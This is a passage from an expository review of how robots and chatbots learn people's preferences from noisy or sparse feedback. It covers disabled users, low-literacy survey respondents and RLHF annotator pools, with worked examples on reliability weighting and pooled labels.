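The therapists in that study marked the language model down for not adjusting settings to a person's diagnosis before the person had said anything. Such an adjustment might save a tired person from having to explain that her wheelchair needs extra space. But two people with the same spinal cord injury may want very different things from a robot, and the one who differs from the therapist's expectations would have to use her few answers to correct them.

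Other people's preferences can also supply a prior. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) used complete preference profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations from a chatbot often want worked examples too. After five questions, their system predicted the rest of a new user's preferences. Its answers matched simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system that learned everything by trial and error.

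Bose and colleagues note that a response designed for the average person fails people who differ from the average. Patterns in other people's preferences can also mislead a robot. Among people without impairments, those who ask a robot to move slowly might also want it to keep its distance because the robot makes them nervous. A woman with limited reach might want it to move slowly but come close. A robot that relied on the usual pattern would put things out of her reach.

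A language model can provide a prior when there are no earlier users to learn from. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, asked one to estimate trade-offs, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, and started a choice model from its answers. On seven sets of choices, on topics such as transport, cars and credit cards, this improved predictions by 5 to 40 percentage points before the system had seen any of the person's choices. By one measure of prediction quality, the language model's answers were as useful as a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people.

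On most of the datasets, the language model did almost as well without any information about the individual. Its prior therefore mostly reflects information about the task and people in general. There is plenty of text about how people travel or buy cars, but much less about how close someone with a spinal cord injury wants a robot's hand to come to her face.

The plausible ranges that the language model gave were also far too narrow. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen them about 16-fold to make them useful, and ended up setting the width themselves. A prior that is 16 times too narrow has a variance 256 times too small, which makes k 256 times too large. If k should be 1, five answers should get 83% of the weight in the estimate, but with this prior they would get 2%.

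The robot could then ignore what a person keeps telling it, much as a sip-and-puff system can override a deliberate hard puff because it expects a soft one. A designer can reduce this risk by using a wide prior, showing the person what the robot has assumed, and letting her change those assumptions directly.

### How often disabled people take part in studies

Designers who want priors that reflect disabled people's preferences need data from disabled people. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2024) reviews 87 papers with user studies of robots meant to help people with disabilities or older adults. Half of the studies had no participants with disabilities. Some simulated disability instead, for example by giving people blindfolds or braces.

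Only 14 of the 87 papers explored what users need, and disabled people took part in nearly all of those studies. Most evaluations of finished systems involved only people without disabilities. Only four papers collected data to train a model, so designers have little to build a prior from.

Nanavati and colleagues warn against assuming that results from people without disabilities apply to the intended users. They also ask researchers to justify their measures of success, because users don't always want a robot to be as fast or accurate as possible. They suggest using remote and video studies to include more disabled people, and the kitchen study shows that people with severe paralysis can give detailed feedback on videos.

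A more recent review, *User Involvement in Robotic Wheelchair Development* (Chavarria, Price Torrendell and colleagues, 2026), found similar gaps in work published from 2015 to 2025. Of 399 records, 50 passed the first screening. The researchers then excluded 27 of these because they lacked clear evidence that disabled users took part, which left 23 studies. Some of the excluded papers claimed to be user-centred but relied on substitutes such as able-bodied participants, dummies or simulated users.

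When disabled users did take part, they mostly evaluated a wheelchair late in its development, after the designers had decided what it would do by default and what its users could change.

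## Low literacy and numeracy in choice surveys and chatbot ratings

Few studies have directly tested reward learning with people who have trouble reading or using numbers. In one of the few studies that come close, Aribandi, Agrawal and Chakraborty (*Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems*, 2021) asked five people to rate and rank a voice assistant but did not train a reward model on the answers.

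The best evidence comes from health researchers who run discrete choice experiments. In these surveys, people repeatedly choose between options such as two vaccines. Each option is a short list of features, such as effectiveness and cost, whose values change between questions. The researchers then estimate a weight for each feature by fitting the same exponential formula that robots use to learn from comparisons.

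People learn literacy and numeracy through schooling and practice, and a low score doesn't measure intelligence. Several of the studies also trace people's errors to how a question was worded or laid out.

### Why an inconsistent group seems to care less

Analysts can estimate only the product of each weight and the consistency parameter β from people's choices. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) explain in *Discrete choice models* that analysts conventionally set β to 1 and report the product as the weight. This makes people who answer less consistently look as if they care less.

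Suppose two groups of kidney patients have the same preferences. Both value each extra year that a transplant lasts at 1 and each extra month of waiting at −0.25.

| | Group with β = 2 | Group with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How often they pick a kidney that lasts a year longer, for the same wait | 88% | 62% |
| Fitted weight of an extra year | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fitted weight of an extra month's wait | −0.5 | −0.125 |
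| Months they would wait for an extra year | 4 | 4 |

The second group appears, from the fitted weights, to care a quarter as much about both features as the first. The ratio of the two weights is correct for both groups, because β cancels out. Analysts can therefore use the ratio to work out how much of one feature a group would trade for the other, but they can't use the fitted weights to work out which group cares more.

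A learner can recover the ratios between differences in value only if people's errors follow the standard model. Suppose someone with β = 1 can't understand 30% of the questions and guesses on those. She picks the better of two options 66% of the time when they differ in value by 1, and 84% of the time when they differ by 4. A Bradley–Terry learner that estimated each difference separately would get 0.67 and 1.64, so the second difference would appear 2.4 times as large as the first instead of four times.

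### Numeracy and consistency

Genie, Poudel and colleagues, in *Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments*, measured how β varies with numeracy. They surveyed patients in Italy about kidney transplants and asked each patient three numeracy questions. β was 18% higher for patients who got one question right than for those who got none right, 39% higher for those who got two right and 63% higher for those who got all three right. Two online surveys, about COVID-19 vaccines and rheumatoid arthritis, also linked higher numeracy to more consistent choices.

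If patients with no correct answers chose the better of two options 70% of the time, patients with a β 63% higher would choose it 80% of the time. The number of answers a learner needs is proportional to 1/β², so it would need about 2.7 times as many answers from the first group to be equally sure of their preferences.

The groups differed in their trade-offs as well as their consistency. Patients with no correct answers would wait about 42 months for a kidney with the standard risk of infection, while those with three correct answers would wait 24. A lower β alone would not change this ratio of infection risk to waiting time. Patients with low numeracy may have given too little weight to the number of months, but that should also have lengthened the time they would wait for a longer-lasting kidney or a lower risk of cancer, and those waiting times did not differ significantly between the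 groups. These patients may really have feared infection more, or understood the risk differently.

A much larger survey found a similar pattern for education. *Assessing disability weights* reports how 30,660 people in four European countries chose between two imaginary health programmes. When the second programme helped 10,000 people instead of 1,500, the share choosing it rose by 12 percentage points among people with the least education, 16 in the middle group and 19 among those with the most. A lower β would explain the smaller rise among people with less education, but so would less attention to the number of people helped. All three groups responded less than the researchers had expected.

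Correcting for β can make an apparent difference between groups disappear. Ozawa, Grewal and Bridges (2016) surveyed 160 households for *Household Size and the Decision to Purchase Health Insurance in Cambodia*. Better coverage of hospital fees multiplied the odds of choosing a plan by 14.15 in large households and by 8.58 in small ones. These odds ratios are the exponentials of the fitted weights, 2.65 and 2.15.

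The researchers estimated that β was 1.227 times as high in the large households, a figure only just distinguishable from 1. Dividing 2.65 by 1.227 gives 2.16, or an odds ratio of about 8.7, almost the same as for small households. The study compared households by size, but the same correction applies to any two groups, including groups that differ in literacy. Vass, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Scale heterogeneity in healthcare discrete choice experiments*, warn that apparent differences between subgroups can reflect what people want, how consistently they choose, or both.

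### When the correction hides a real difference

To check whether two groups want the same things, analysts fit one set of weights to both and let only β differ. If this model fits about as well as one with separate weights for each group, they often conclude that the groups have the same preferences.

Davis and colleagues show how this can fail by simulating two groups of 5,000 people. Group A cared about four features, while group B cared about only two of them and chose more erratically. The test found no evidence that their preferences differed (p = 0.9995), and it estimated group B's β at 0.32 times group A's. An analyst who reported only group A's weights would conclude that group B answered less consistently but cared about all four features, when it cared about only two.

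In this simulation, group B's answers happened to lean slightly the same way as group A's on the two features that group B ignored, but they were too noisy to distinguish this from no preference. The noisier a group's answers are, the harder it is for the test to detect that its preferences differ from another group's. A group with low numeracy could therefore be assigned the preferences of a more numerate one, much as a person who gives few answers is assigned the designer's prior.

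The researchers also used a real survey of 318 people about compensating for damage to marine wildlife. They separated out 68 people who seemed to have answered at random. At the usual 5% threshold, the test still did not reject the idea that these people shared everyone else's preferences, but this required a β about 0.00000002 times that of the others. An analyst would notice a value that small, whereas 0.32 looks ordinary. Davis and colleagues recommend publishing each group's rescaled weights and their statistical significance, so that readers can see which preferences the group's own answers support.

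### Choosing by fewer features

Some people consider only part of the information in a question. In *Exploring how individuals complete the choice tasks in a discrete choice experiment*, Veldwijk, Determann and colleagues (2016) asked 70 people in the Netherlands to think aloud as they answered. Half, mostly mothers, chose between vaccines for a child, and the other half, all men, chose between prostate cancer screening programmes. Each option had five features.

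People with less education tended to give reasons based on fewer features. In the vaccine survey, 81% of them mentioned three or more, compared with 100% of people with a degree. In the screening survey, the figures were 71% and 83%.

The results for health literacy, the ability to understand and use health information, were less clear, and the researchers could compare it only among the men. A slightly larger share of the men with low health literacy mentioned three or more features in their reasons (12 of 15, compared with 14 of 19 men with high health literacy), but a smaller share weighed the features against each other (5 of 15, compared with 9 of 19). These groups are too small for statistical tests.

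Sixteen people used fewer than three features throughout. Nine said that no other features mattered to them. The other seven found it hard to compare more features at once or didn't understand some of them.

People who don't understand a feature and people who don't care about it can make the same choices. Suppose a mother cares more about rare side effects than about cost, but chooses by cost alone because she can't easily compare "1 in 100,000" with "1 in 1,000,000". A learner will give side effects a weight of zero. Its estimate of β, which measures how consistently she chooses, may also be high, because it is easy to be consistent when choosing by one feature. The zero weight would be correct for a mother who chose by cost because she didn't mind the side effects. To tell the two mothers apart, someone has to ask them why they chose as they did, or present the risks in a form that both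 can compare.

Many people also had trouble with the wording, even when they could do the arithmetic. In the vaccine survey, 94% correctly calculated how many children would have a severe side effect, but only 37% defined the side effect as the questionnaire had. More than half also had other effects in mind, such as fever or death. Veldwijk and colleagues expect this to make side effects look more important than they would under the survey's definition. They suggest having a researcher present to answer questions, or letting people listen to the explanations.

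A survey in eight European countries used colours and kept some features the same in both options to make the choices easier. *Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care* reports that the share of patients who still found the questionnaire difficult ranged from 8.4% in Hungary to 35.3% in Norway.

Discarding inconsistent answers can also disproportionately exclude people with little education or low literacy. In a Swiss survey of 4,745 people, described in *Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision-Making*, 26% failed a consistency test, and failure was linked to low education and lower health literacy. The researchers kept everyone in so that the sample would represent the population, and they note that inconsistent answers can come from fatigue or from learning during the survey.

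### Trouble with "agree" and "strongly agree"

Rating scales don't require people to compare several features at once, but they can still be hard to use. In *Health Literacy, Education, and Internal Consistency of Psychological Scales*, Chen, Schofield and colleagues gave 1,005 people in the United States a set of questionnaires with 13 subscales. They measured how closely each person's answers to related questions agreed, usually on a range from 0 to 1. People with limited health literacy gave significantly less consistent answers on five subscales. On one about enjoying difficult thinking, for example, their consistency was 0.63, compared with 0.82 for everyone else. People with no education beyond high school were less consistent on four subscales.

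The researchers found no significant difference on most of the subscales. A low score also doesn't show what went wrong, since people may have answered carelessly or understood related questions differently.

Massey (2025), in *Survey Practice in Non-Survey-Literate Populations*, describes 80 interviews in Rio de Janeiro, mostly with mothers who had little education and lived in poor neighbourhoods that researchers rarely visit. The interviewees answered a draft UNICEF survey about schooling and then explained their answers. One part of the survey asked whether they strongly agreed, agreed, disagreed or strongly disagreed with a series of opinions.

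Several people saw no difference between "agree" and "strongly agree". One explained, "Either I agree or disagree." She might have chosen either answer for the same opinion, so a learner that counted her "strongly agree" as a stronger preference would be inaccurate. Another person wanted to choose both "strongly agree" and "disagree". One unknowingly gave answers opposite to what she thought, and another became so tired that she answered only "agree" until the interviewer stopped.

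These problems were less noticeable in questions about facts from people's own lives. Massey attributes them largely to people's unfamiliarity with surveys. Many were nervous about giving a wrong answer, and some thought the researchers had come to offer help. Respondents often had plenty to say about their children's schooling but couldn't fit it into the options.

Interviewers in rural Nepal saw people reverse their answers too. *Validating an Agency-based Tool for Measuring Women's Empowerment* gives the example of a respondent who strongly disagreed with the statement that she didn't work outside the home because she would get into trouble if she did. She explained that her parents would scold her if she worked outside. Her explanation supports the statement, so she had chosen the wrong answer even though she could explain her view clearly.

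Part of the problem was the questionnaire's Nepali terms for "agree" and "disagree". Local terms varied from village to village, and some people recognised only words closer to "true" and "false". Using terms from the respondent's own village might solve this.

### Agreeing out of habit or politeness

Some people agree with statements whatever their content, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. *Clusters of cultures* reports that it is more common among older people and people with less education, and that a demanding questionnaire can contribute to it. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* warns that analysts who ignore acquiescence can mistake it for a real difference in opinion between groups.

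Questionnaire designers can correct for a habit of agreeing by including statements that describe the same thing in opposite ways. *Two Forms of Social Inequality in Students' Socio-Emotional Skills* uses this approach. Suppose a woman dislikes how fast a robot moves. On a five-point scale, she should give a 2 to "I like the robot's speed" and a 4 to "I dislike the robot's speed". If her habit of agreeing adds one point to each, she gives a 3 and a 5. Reversing the second answer turns the 5 into a 1, and averaging 3 and 1 gives the correct score of 2.

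The correction works only if she reads both statements correctly. If she has no habit of agreeing but misses the "dis" in "dislike", she will give a 2 to both. Reversing the second answer then gives an average of 3, and the robot will conclude that she doesn't mind its speed.

People may also choose an answer to please whoever is asking. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in 450 interviews in Bangalore, India (*"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, 2012). Respondents were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it.

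If this means choosing the interviewer's version 2.5 times as often as an equally good alternative, people would choose it about 71% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, politeness would be worth 0.92 units of reward. The interviewer's version would still win 60% of the comparisons if it were really half a unit worse. Hiding who made each version might prevent this bias.

People with higher literacy also give polite ratings. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) found that chatbot users in general were much more lenient when they rated a chatbot than when they described it in an interview.

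### Speaking to chatbots instead of typing

Voice makes AI services usable for people who can't easily read or type. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes telephone lines as indispensable for reaching women and older farmers. The advisory services still worked poorly for many people who couldn't read or who spoke minority languages.

A system that learns only from typed messages may hear little from these users. Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *CataractBot*, tested a WhatsApp chatbot at an eye hospital in Bangalore with 19 cataract patients and 30 people accompanying them. The patients sent 89 messages:

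| Language the patient chose | Typed | Spoken | Tapped a suggested question |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35 | 0 | 6 |
| An Indian language | 8 | 26 | 14 |

Patients using Indian languages sent 54% of all these messages but only 19% of the typed ones. Most of the spoken messages came from older people who could read only a little. Patients also had reasons to speak besides low literacy. Indian scripts are hard to type on a phone, and patients sent 18 of the 26 spoken messages after surgery, when the hospital had advised them to limit screen use.

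The people accompanying patients were typically younger and better educated, and they sent another 254 messages. Some patients let them ask all the questions. A chatbot that learned from everyone's messages would therefore learn mostly what relatives wanted to know.

In the five-person pilot by Aribandi and colleagues, people's preferences also depended on how the researchers asked. The participants had little or no schooling beyond eighth grade, and none had used a voice assistant before. They asked four versions of a bot about farming in spoken Hindi. The versions gave the same answers but differed in voice and friendliness. When participants ranked the versions, they favoured the two with cartoon faces and personal greetings, and all five preferred the female-voiced one to its male counterpart. When they rated each version separately for trust, their scores depended mainly on whether the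 bot had understood them and answered correctly.

A reward model trained on the rankings would learn that people wanted a friendly character, while one trained on the ratings would learn that they wanted to be understood. The ratings also mix the quality of the answer with that of the speech recognition, so a good reply could score badly because the bot had misheard the question. Participants were at least willing to criticise the bot in front of an interviewer, since they always gave it a low trust score when it failed to understand them.

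### Who rates chatbot answers

Many people, including those who read well, leave no written feedback. Groen, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Crowd-Based Requirements Engineering for Digital Farming*, found only 6,280 distinct reviews of 24 farming apps, and nearly a third of the reviews were ten characters or shorter. In a sample of the longer reviews, 41% contained nothing useful to developers. The researchers attribute the lack of reviews to farmers' long working days, not to literacy. They built an app that records spoken feedback, and five farmers who tried it responded well.

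Even software developers rarely rate chatbot answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 of them for nine weeks as they used a coding assistant, and found that they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 0.6% of its replies. A low response rate therefore doesn't show that someone has trouble with the interface. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users also rarely express positive feedback in ordinary chat logs, so a user who says nothing may be satisfied.

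Paid raters provide more feedback, but they can be a narrow group. For *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), 428 people compared interfaces that language models had generated. All were native English speakers in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree and more than 1,000 completed online tasks. They were experienced with the kind of question that confused people in Rio. Even practised raters can be inconsistent, and training a model on this group's choices would give it no evidence about what people with little schooling want.

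Public rating sites have a wider range of users, but their data still overrepresent some groups. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, examined 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. English accounted for 76.3% of them, although only an estimated 25.9% of internet users use English. These figures don't measure literacy, and people who read well in Hindi may be as absent from the data as people who can't read.

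The choice of raters can change which answers get the highest ratings. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) reports that, according to organisations running health chatbots in India, community health workers tended to prefer short answers, while patients and their carers preferred longer, more reassuring ones. If health workers did all the rating because they found it easier, the chatbot would learn to be brief with patients as well.

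Raters can explain their choices aloud instead of in writing. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbot answers in many languages, raters chose the better of two answers and recorded an explanation of 20 to 35 seconds. Such a recording could show that a rater had misunderstood the question or picked an option by mistake, as spoken explanations did in Nepal. The system would also have to read the answers aloud to people who can't read them.

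## Pooled training data: whose preferences count when some people's labels are noisier

An assistive robot can learn from the one person who uses it, but companies usually train a chatbot on comparisons from many people and give everyone the result. People with noisy feedback channels then share a dataset with people whose labels are reliable, and they can lose influence over the chatbot even if each of their labels is more likely to be right than wrong.

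The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Liu and colleagues describe it, developers first fine-tune a language model on human-written answers. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to the annotators' choices. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

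To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score. They then adjust it to make this total as large as possible:

the sum, over every comparison, of log(1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β for everyone. Raj (2026) points out in *PEBS* that the formula omits the annotator's identity, so the reward model can't account for who gave which label.

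### Two groups who want opposite answers

Suppose half of a chatbot's annotators enter their labels with a keyboard and half with a switch. The keyboard users prefer a short answer to a long one by one unit of reward, and the switch users prefer the long answer by one unit. The keyboard users have a β of 5, so they choose the short answer 99% of the time. The switch users have a β of 0.5, so they choose the long answer only 62% of the time.

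| | Share of pooled labels for the short answer | Share for the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| If both groups had a β of 5 | 50% | 50% |
| β of 5 and 0.5, same number of labels from each group | 69% | 31% |
| β of 5 and 0.5, switch users give a tenth as many labels | 94% | 6% |

Both groups care equally, so their preferences average out to a tie. The pooled labels favour the keyboard users because the switch users' mistaken labels cancel out some of their correct ones. The switch users would have to give about four times as many labels as the keyboard users to make the split even, and they are likely to give fewer.

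A robot trained only on a switch user's labels would still learn that she prefers the long answer, even if some of those labels were randomly wrong. The errors change the outcome only when her labels are pooled with conflicting labels from someone else.

The last step of training can make a chatbot give the majority's preferred answer almost every time, even when the majority is modest. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives each answer half the time. After training, the odds of a short answer are exp(gap ÷ τ), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' scores and τ is the strength of the penalty. A 69% majority produces a gap of 0.78. With τ at 1, the chatbot gives the short answer 69% of the time, but with τ at 0.1 the odds are about 2,400 to 1, so it almost never gives the other answer, which half its annotators wanted.

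### What a reliability correction does

A developer who notices that some labels are noisier might give each group its own β but still assume that one reward describes what everyone wants, which makes the result worse in this example.

Switch users choose the short answer 38% of the time. If the shared reward ranks that answer higher, any β above zero predicts that they will choose it more than half the time. The closest possible prediction is 50%, at β = 0, so the learner treats their labels as random. The reward model then learns only from the keyboard users, which raises the majority from 69% to 99%.

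If the learner instead ranked the long answer higher and gave the keyboard users a β of zero, it would fit the data very badly, because it would be treating their nearly unanimous choices as coin flips. Switch users would need to give about 22 times as many labels as keyboard users before this ranking became the better explanation. Without the correction, they needed four times as many for a tie.

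Some methods allow β to fall below zero. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) do this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* and describe annotators with a β of zero or less as "non-expert or even adversarial". A β of −0.5 would predict the switch users' choices exactly, by treating them as people who tend to pick the worse answer.

Developers normally estimate β from many questions, which reduces the effect. If the two groups agree about most things, the estimate of the switch users' β will be close to its true value of 0.5. Their dissent on answer length then narrows the gap, but the shared reward still favours the short answer by 0.71. The gap would be 1 with the keyboard users alone and zero with an equal average of the two groups.

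The same correction is right when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose both groups prefer the short answer, but only by 0.1. Keyboard users will choose it 62% of the time and switch users 51%, so a label from a keyboard user carries over 90 times as much information. Giving keyboard users' labels more weight helps switch users too, because those labels are better evidence of what both groups want.

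The labels may not show whether switch users prefer the long answer or the switch is misrecording their choices. Suppose they prefer the short answer by one unit, but the switch records 40% of their presses for "short" as "long". The labels would show them choosing the short answer 37% of the time, almost exactly as often as switch users who prefer the long one. To find out which is happening, a developer has to test the switch or ask the people who use it.

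How to treat dissent also depends on why the developer is asking. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgement, providing evidence about some fact, and having authority of their own as representatives of the public. Liu and his co-authors give the example of a prompt asking who the president of South Africa is. Annotators who compare the accuracy of two replies are providing evidence, so it makes sense to trust the reliable ones more. But if they are deciding how long the chatbot's answers should be for everyone, giving a noisy annotator less weight takes away part of that person's say. The paper recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, such as accuracy and length, and choosing a role for each.

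*NUTMEG* (2025) shows the same effect in a comparison of methods that estimate each annotator's competence. Traditional methods assume that every item has one correct label. As a minority group disagreed with the majority on more items, these methods got worse at recovering the minority's true labels but stayed accurate for the majority. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the decline.

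### How consistent are annotators?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether labels express real preferences before pooling them. They analysed two datasets of scores on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts.

The researchers looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

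Some of these pairs were less alike than that. Only 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had the same prompt, answer and chatbot. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. The other three pairs made the same request in different words, and 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. That is better evidence of inconsistency, though it still depends on the researchers' view that the wording made no difference.

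Inconsistent annotators also gave different verdicts. The researchers divided the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within a theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings

The half of annotators with the lower ratios rated content as 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that leaving out the high-inconsistency annotators changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix gives counts instead of a percentage, reporting that the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did.

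If these figures hold more widely, filtering for consistency would make a chatbot stricter. The researchers say it is still unknown whether that would give a better reward model.

The ratio's weakness is that it compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same one. Two of the PluriHarms prompts ask which household objects people use to injure themselves, and one adds that the writer wants to avoid the risks. The researchers expected people to rate that version as less harmful. Someone who rates the two very differently will have a wider spread of ratings within the theme than someone who rates everything about self-harm close to 100. Part of the 13-point gap may therefore reflect a difference between people who judge each prompt by its details and people who judge it by its topic.

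Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to predict which annotators would be inconsistent, and mostly failed. They modeled 97 PluriHarms annotators using age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion and psychological measures, none of which was significant at the 5% level. This counts against the idea that noisy labels come mainly from a few identifiable groups, and the researchers conclude that simple screening by such traits won't work.

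The traits included education but not disability or literacy. Education made almost no difference, but everyone in the sample could read the prompts and complete a long online task. In the Italian kidney survey, patients with higher numeracy chose more consistently. Annotators who struggle with text or with their controls might show a similar gap in consistency if the data included them.

Researchers can test consistency directly by asking people the same question twice. In the two-group example, switch users would repeat their answer only 53% of the time, compared with 99% for keyboard users. Ghafouri and colleagues regard agreement near 50% as a likely sign that a person has no preference, and suggest excluding or down-weighting such labels. This test too could count against the switch users, although they care as much as the keyboard users do.

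The test also uses up labels. The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, making up 5% to 8% of the items each person rates, so each person would rate roughly 190 to 400 items. If someone can rate only 30, at least half of those would be repeats.

### Four ways to model differences between annotators

Recent methods differ in what they assume annotators have in common. Liu, Lu and Sun predict each annotator's β from personal details. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate reliability from how much annotators' labels agree. Raj adjusts for how each person uses the rating scale. Other researchers fit a separate reward model for each person or group.

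| Method | What it needs | What happens to someone with few labels |
|---|---|---|
| β from personal details (Liu, Lu and Sun) | The same details about every annotator | She gets the β of people with similar details |
| Reliability from agreement (Huang and colleagues) | Several people's labels for each item, and annotator identities or a substitute | Her reliability score is unstable and may be very low |
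| Adjustment for each rater (Raj) | Stable identities and about five ratings per person | Her ratings move towards the average person's |
| Separate reward models | Identities or group membership, and enough labels for each model | Her own model is too noisy to use, but she may benefit from a group's |

Liu, Lu and Sun fitted their model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, using details such as age, education, employment, religion and fluency in English. People aged 55 to 64 had a noticeably higher β than the baseline group, as did people who were somewhat familiar with language models. Fluency in English made only a small difference to β.

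This seems to conflict with the failure to predict inconsistency. Raj also examined PRISM and found that, of six traits including age, education and fluency, only gender was reliably linked to how people used the rating scale, and it explained under 2% of the variation. The results probably differ because Liu, Lu and Sun assume a shared reward, so their β depends on how often people agree with the pooled preference as well as on how consistent they are. Older annotators may simply have agreed with it more often. The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow, since the method treats all comparisons as independent although each person gave about 28 on average.

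The participant details the study used from PRISM don't include disability. A woman who answers using a switch would therefore get the β of other people of her age and education, and the learner would give her slips too much weight. Adding disability would help on average, but a person whose switch works well would still get the same β as one whose switch often fails.

Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference". They estimate these preferences and each annotator's error rates by alternating between the two until the estimates settle. The error rates form a table showing how often the annotator records "first", "second" or "tie" for each possible true answer. Such a table can represent a switch that records 40% of presses for B as A, so the method could correct a structured distortion like this if the person wants what the other annotators want. If she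 doesn't, her real preference will appear in the table as an error.

The method also gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. If five equally reliable people are unanimous, the comparison gets a weight of 0.88, and if they split three to two, it gets 0.51. If the two dissenters' reliability scores are half those of the other three, the vote counts as a 75% majority and the weight rises to 0.59, so discounting the dissenters also makes the comparison look more settled.

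Chatbots trained this way usually did better on standard benchmarks. One scored 46.6% against an older GPT-4 model, up from 43.7% with ordinary training, although a few other results fell slightly. These benchmarks measure the general quality of answers, so they can't show how well a chatbot serves people who disagree with the majority.

In the study, annotators with very low reliability scores had mostly labelled too few items for a stable estimate, so someone who tires quickly could look unreliable because she stopped early. The share of comparisons that the method classed as ties also rose, from 12% to 29% in one dataset and from 12% to 32% in the other. Training excludes ties, so it is more likely to omit questions that divide annotators.

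Raj's method leaves the reward model alone and changes how its scores translate into each person's ratings:

predicted rating = slope × shared reward + offset

Someone who uses only the middle of the scale has a small slope, and someone who rates everything generously has a high offset. Estimating these for each person could help with people who see no difference between "agree" and "strongly agree". Raj then averages each person's slope and offset with everyone else's. As with a robot's prior, everyone else's values count for more when the person has given few ratings.

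On PRISM, the method reduced the typical error in predicting people's ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3. It did better than applying the same adjustment to everyone once a person had given five ratings, but worse with only about three.

Suppose a switch user's few ratings suggest a slope of −1, which means she likes what others dislike, while the average slope is 1. If her own ratings get a weight of 0.3, her adjusted slope is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4, so the method predicts that she mildly agrees with everyone else. Raj reports that moving people's estimates towards the average helped 71.9% of people and hurt 28.1%, and recommends checking the effect on minority raters when unusual views matter.

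The adjustment also can't change which answer wins, because any positive slope keeps the answers in the same order. Only one of the 1,394 people in the analysis had a negative adjusted slope, and it was close to zero. In the two-group example, the chatbot would still give short answers.

Separate reward models can give each group the answer it wants, but the model for switch users needs many more labels. A single label from a keyboard user is correct 99% of the time. Switch users would have to give about 43 labels on the same question for a 95% chance that the majority favors the long answer. Using response times might reduce that number if the designer could remove the delay caused by the switch.

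No one will answer the same question 43 times, so models for individuals have to borrow information from other questions or other people. *NUTMEG* borrows within groups, estimating each annotator's competence but keeping a separate set of correct labels for each group. A developer can define the groups from a questionnaire or from patterns in people's labels. Raj reports that P-GenRM, a system that uses learned user prototypes, predicted PRISM ratings better than PEBS did. Both approaches depend on having enough people who want similar things, and they will attribute other people's preferences to anyone who matches no group or prototype.

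### Who gets to label

No correction can help people whose labels never reach the dataset. Companies find many of their annotators through online piecework, and disabled people do take part in it. In *Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) surveyed workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. Of the 1,097 people whose answers they kept, 181 said they had a disability, including 58 with problems in their arms or hands.

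The disabled workers reported more difficulty than other workers in finding tasks they could do and finishing them within the time limit. Forty percent of them said they had trouble finishing on time more often than "sometimes". They were also less likely to have recently done surveys, experiments or voting tasks, the kinds of work most like comparing chatbot answers. They had all managed to use the website and complete a written survey, so the results probably understate the barriers for people who could not.

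Earlier research found similar problems. In *Accessible Crowdwork?*, Zyskowski, Morris and colleagues (2015) interviewed 17 disabled workers and job coaches and surveyed 631 disabled adults. They found that the design of some tasks shut disabled people out and could damage their reputations as workers. *Investigating the accessibility of crowdwork tasks on Mechanical Turk* (2021), whose participants included people with motor and reading impairments, reports that time limits and the way tasks are presented often don't accommodate their needs.

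People who want to label chatbot answers may also have to pass a test. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers at Anthropic chose annotators with strong writing skills because they expected good writers to be better at judging whether answers were helpful and harmless. Another team relied on a "super group" whose labels closely matched those of experts. A writing test would exclude many people with low literacy, even if they could listen to two answers and say which was more useful.

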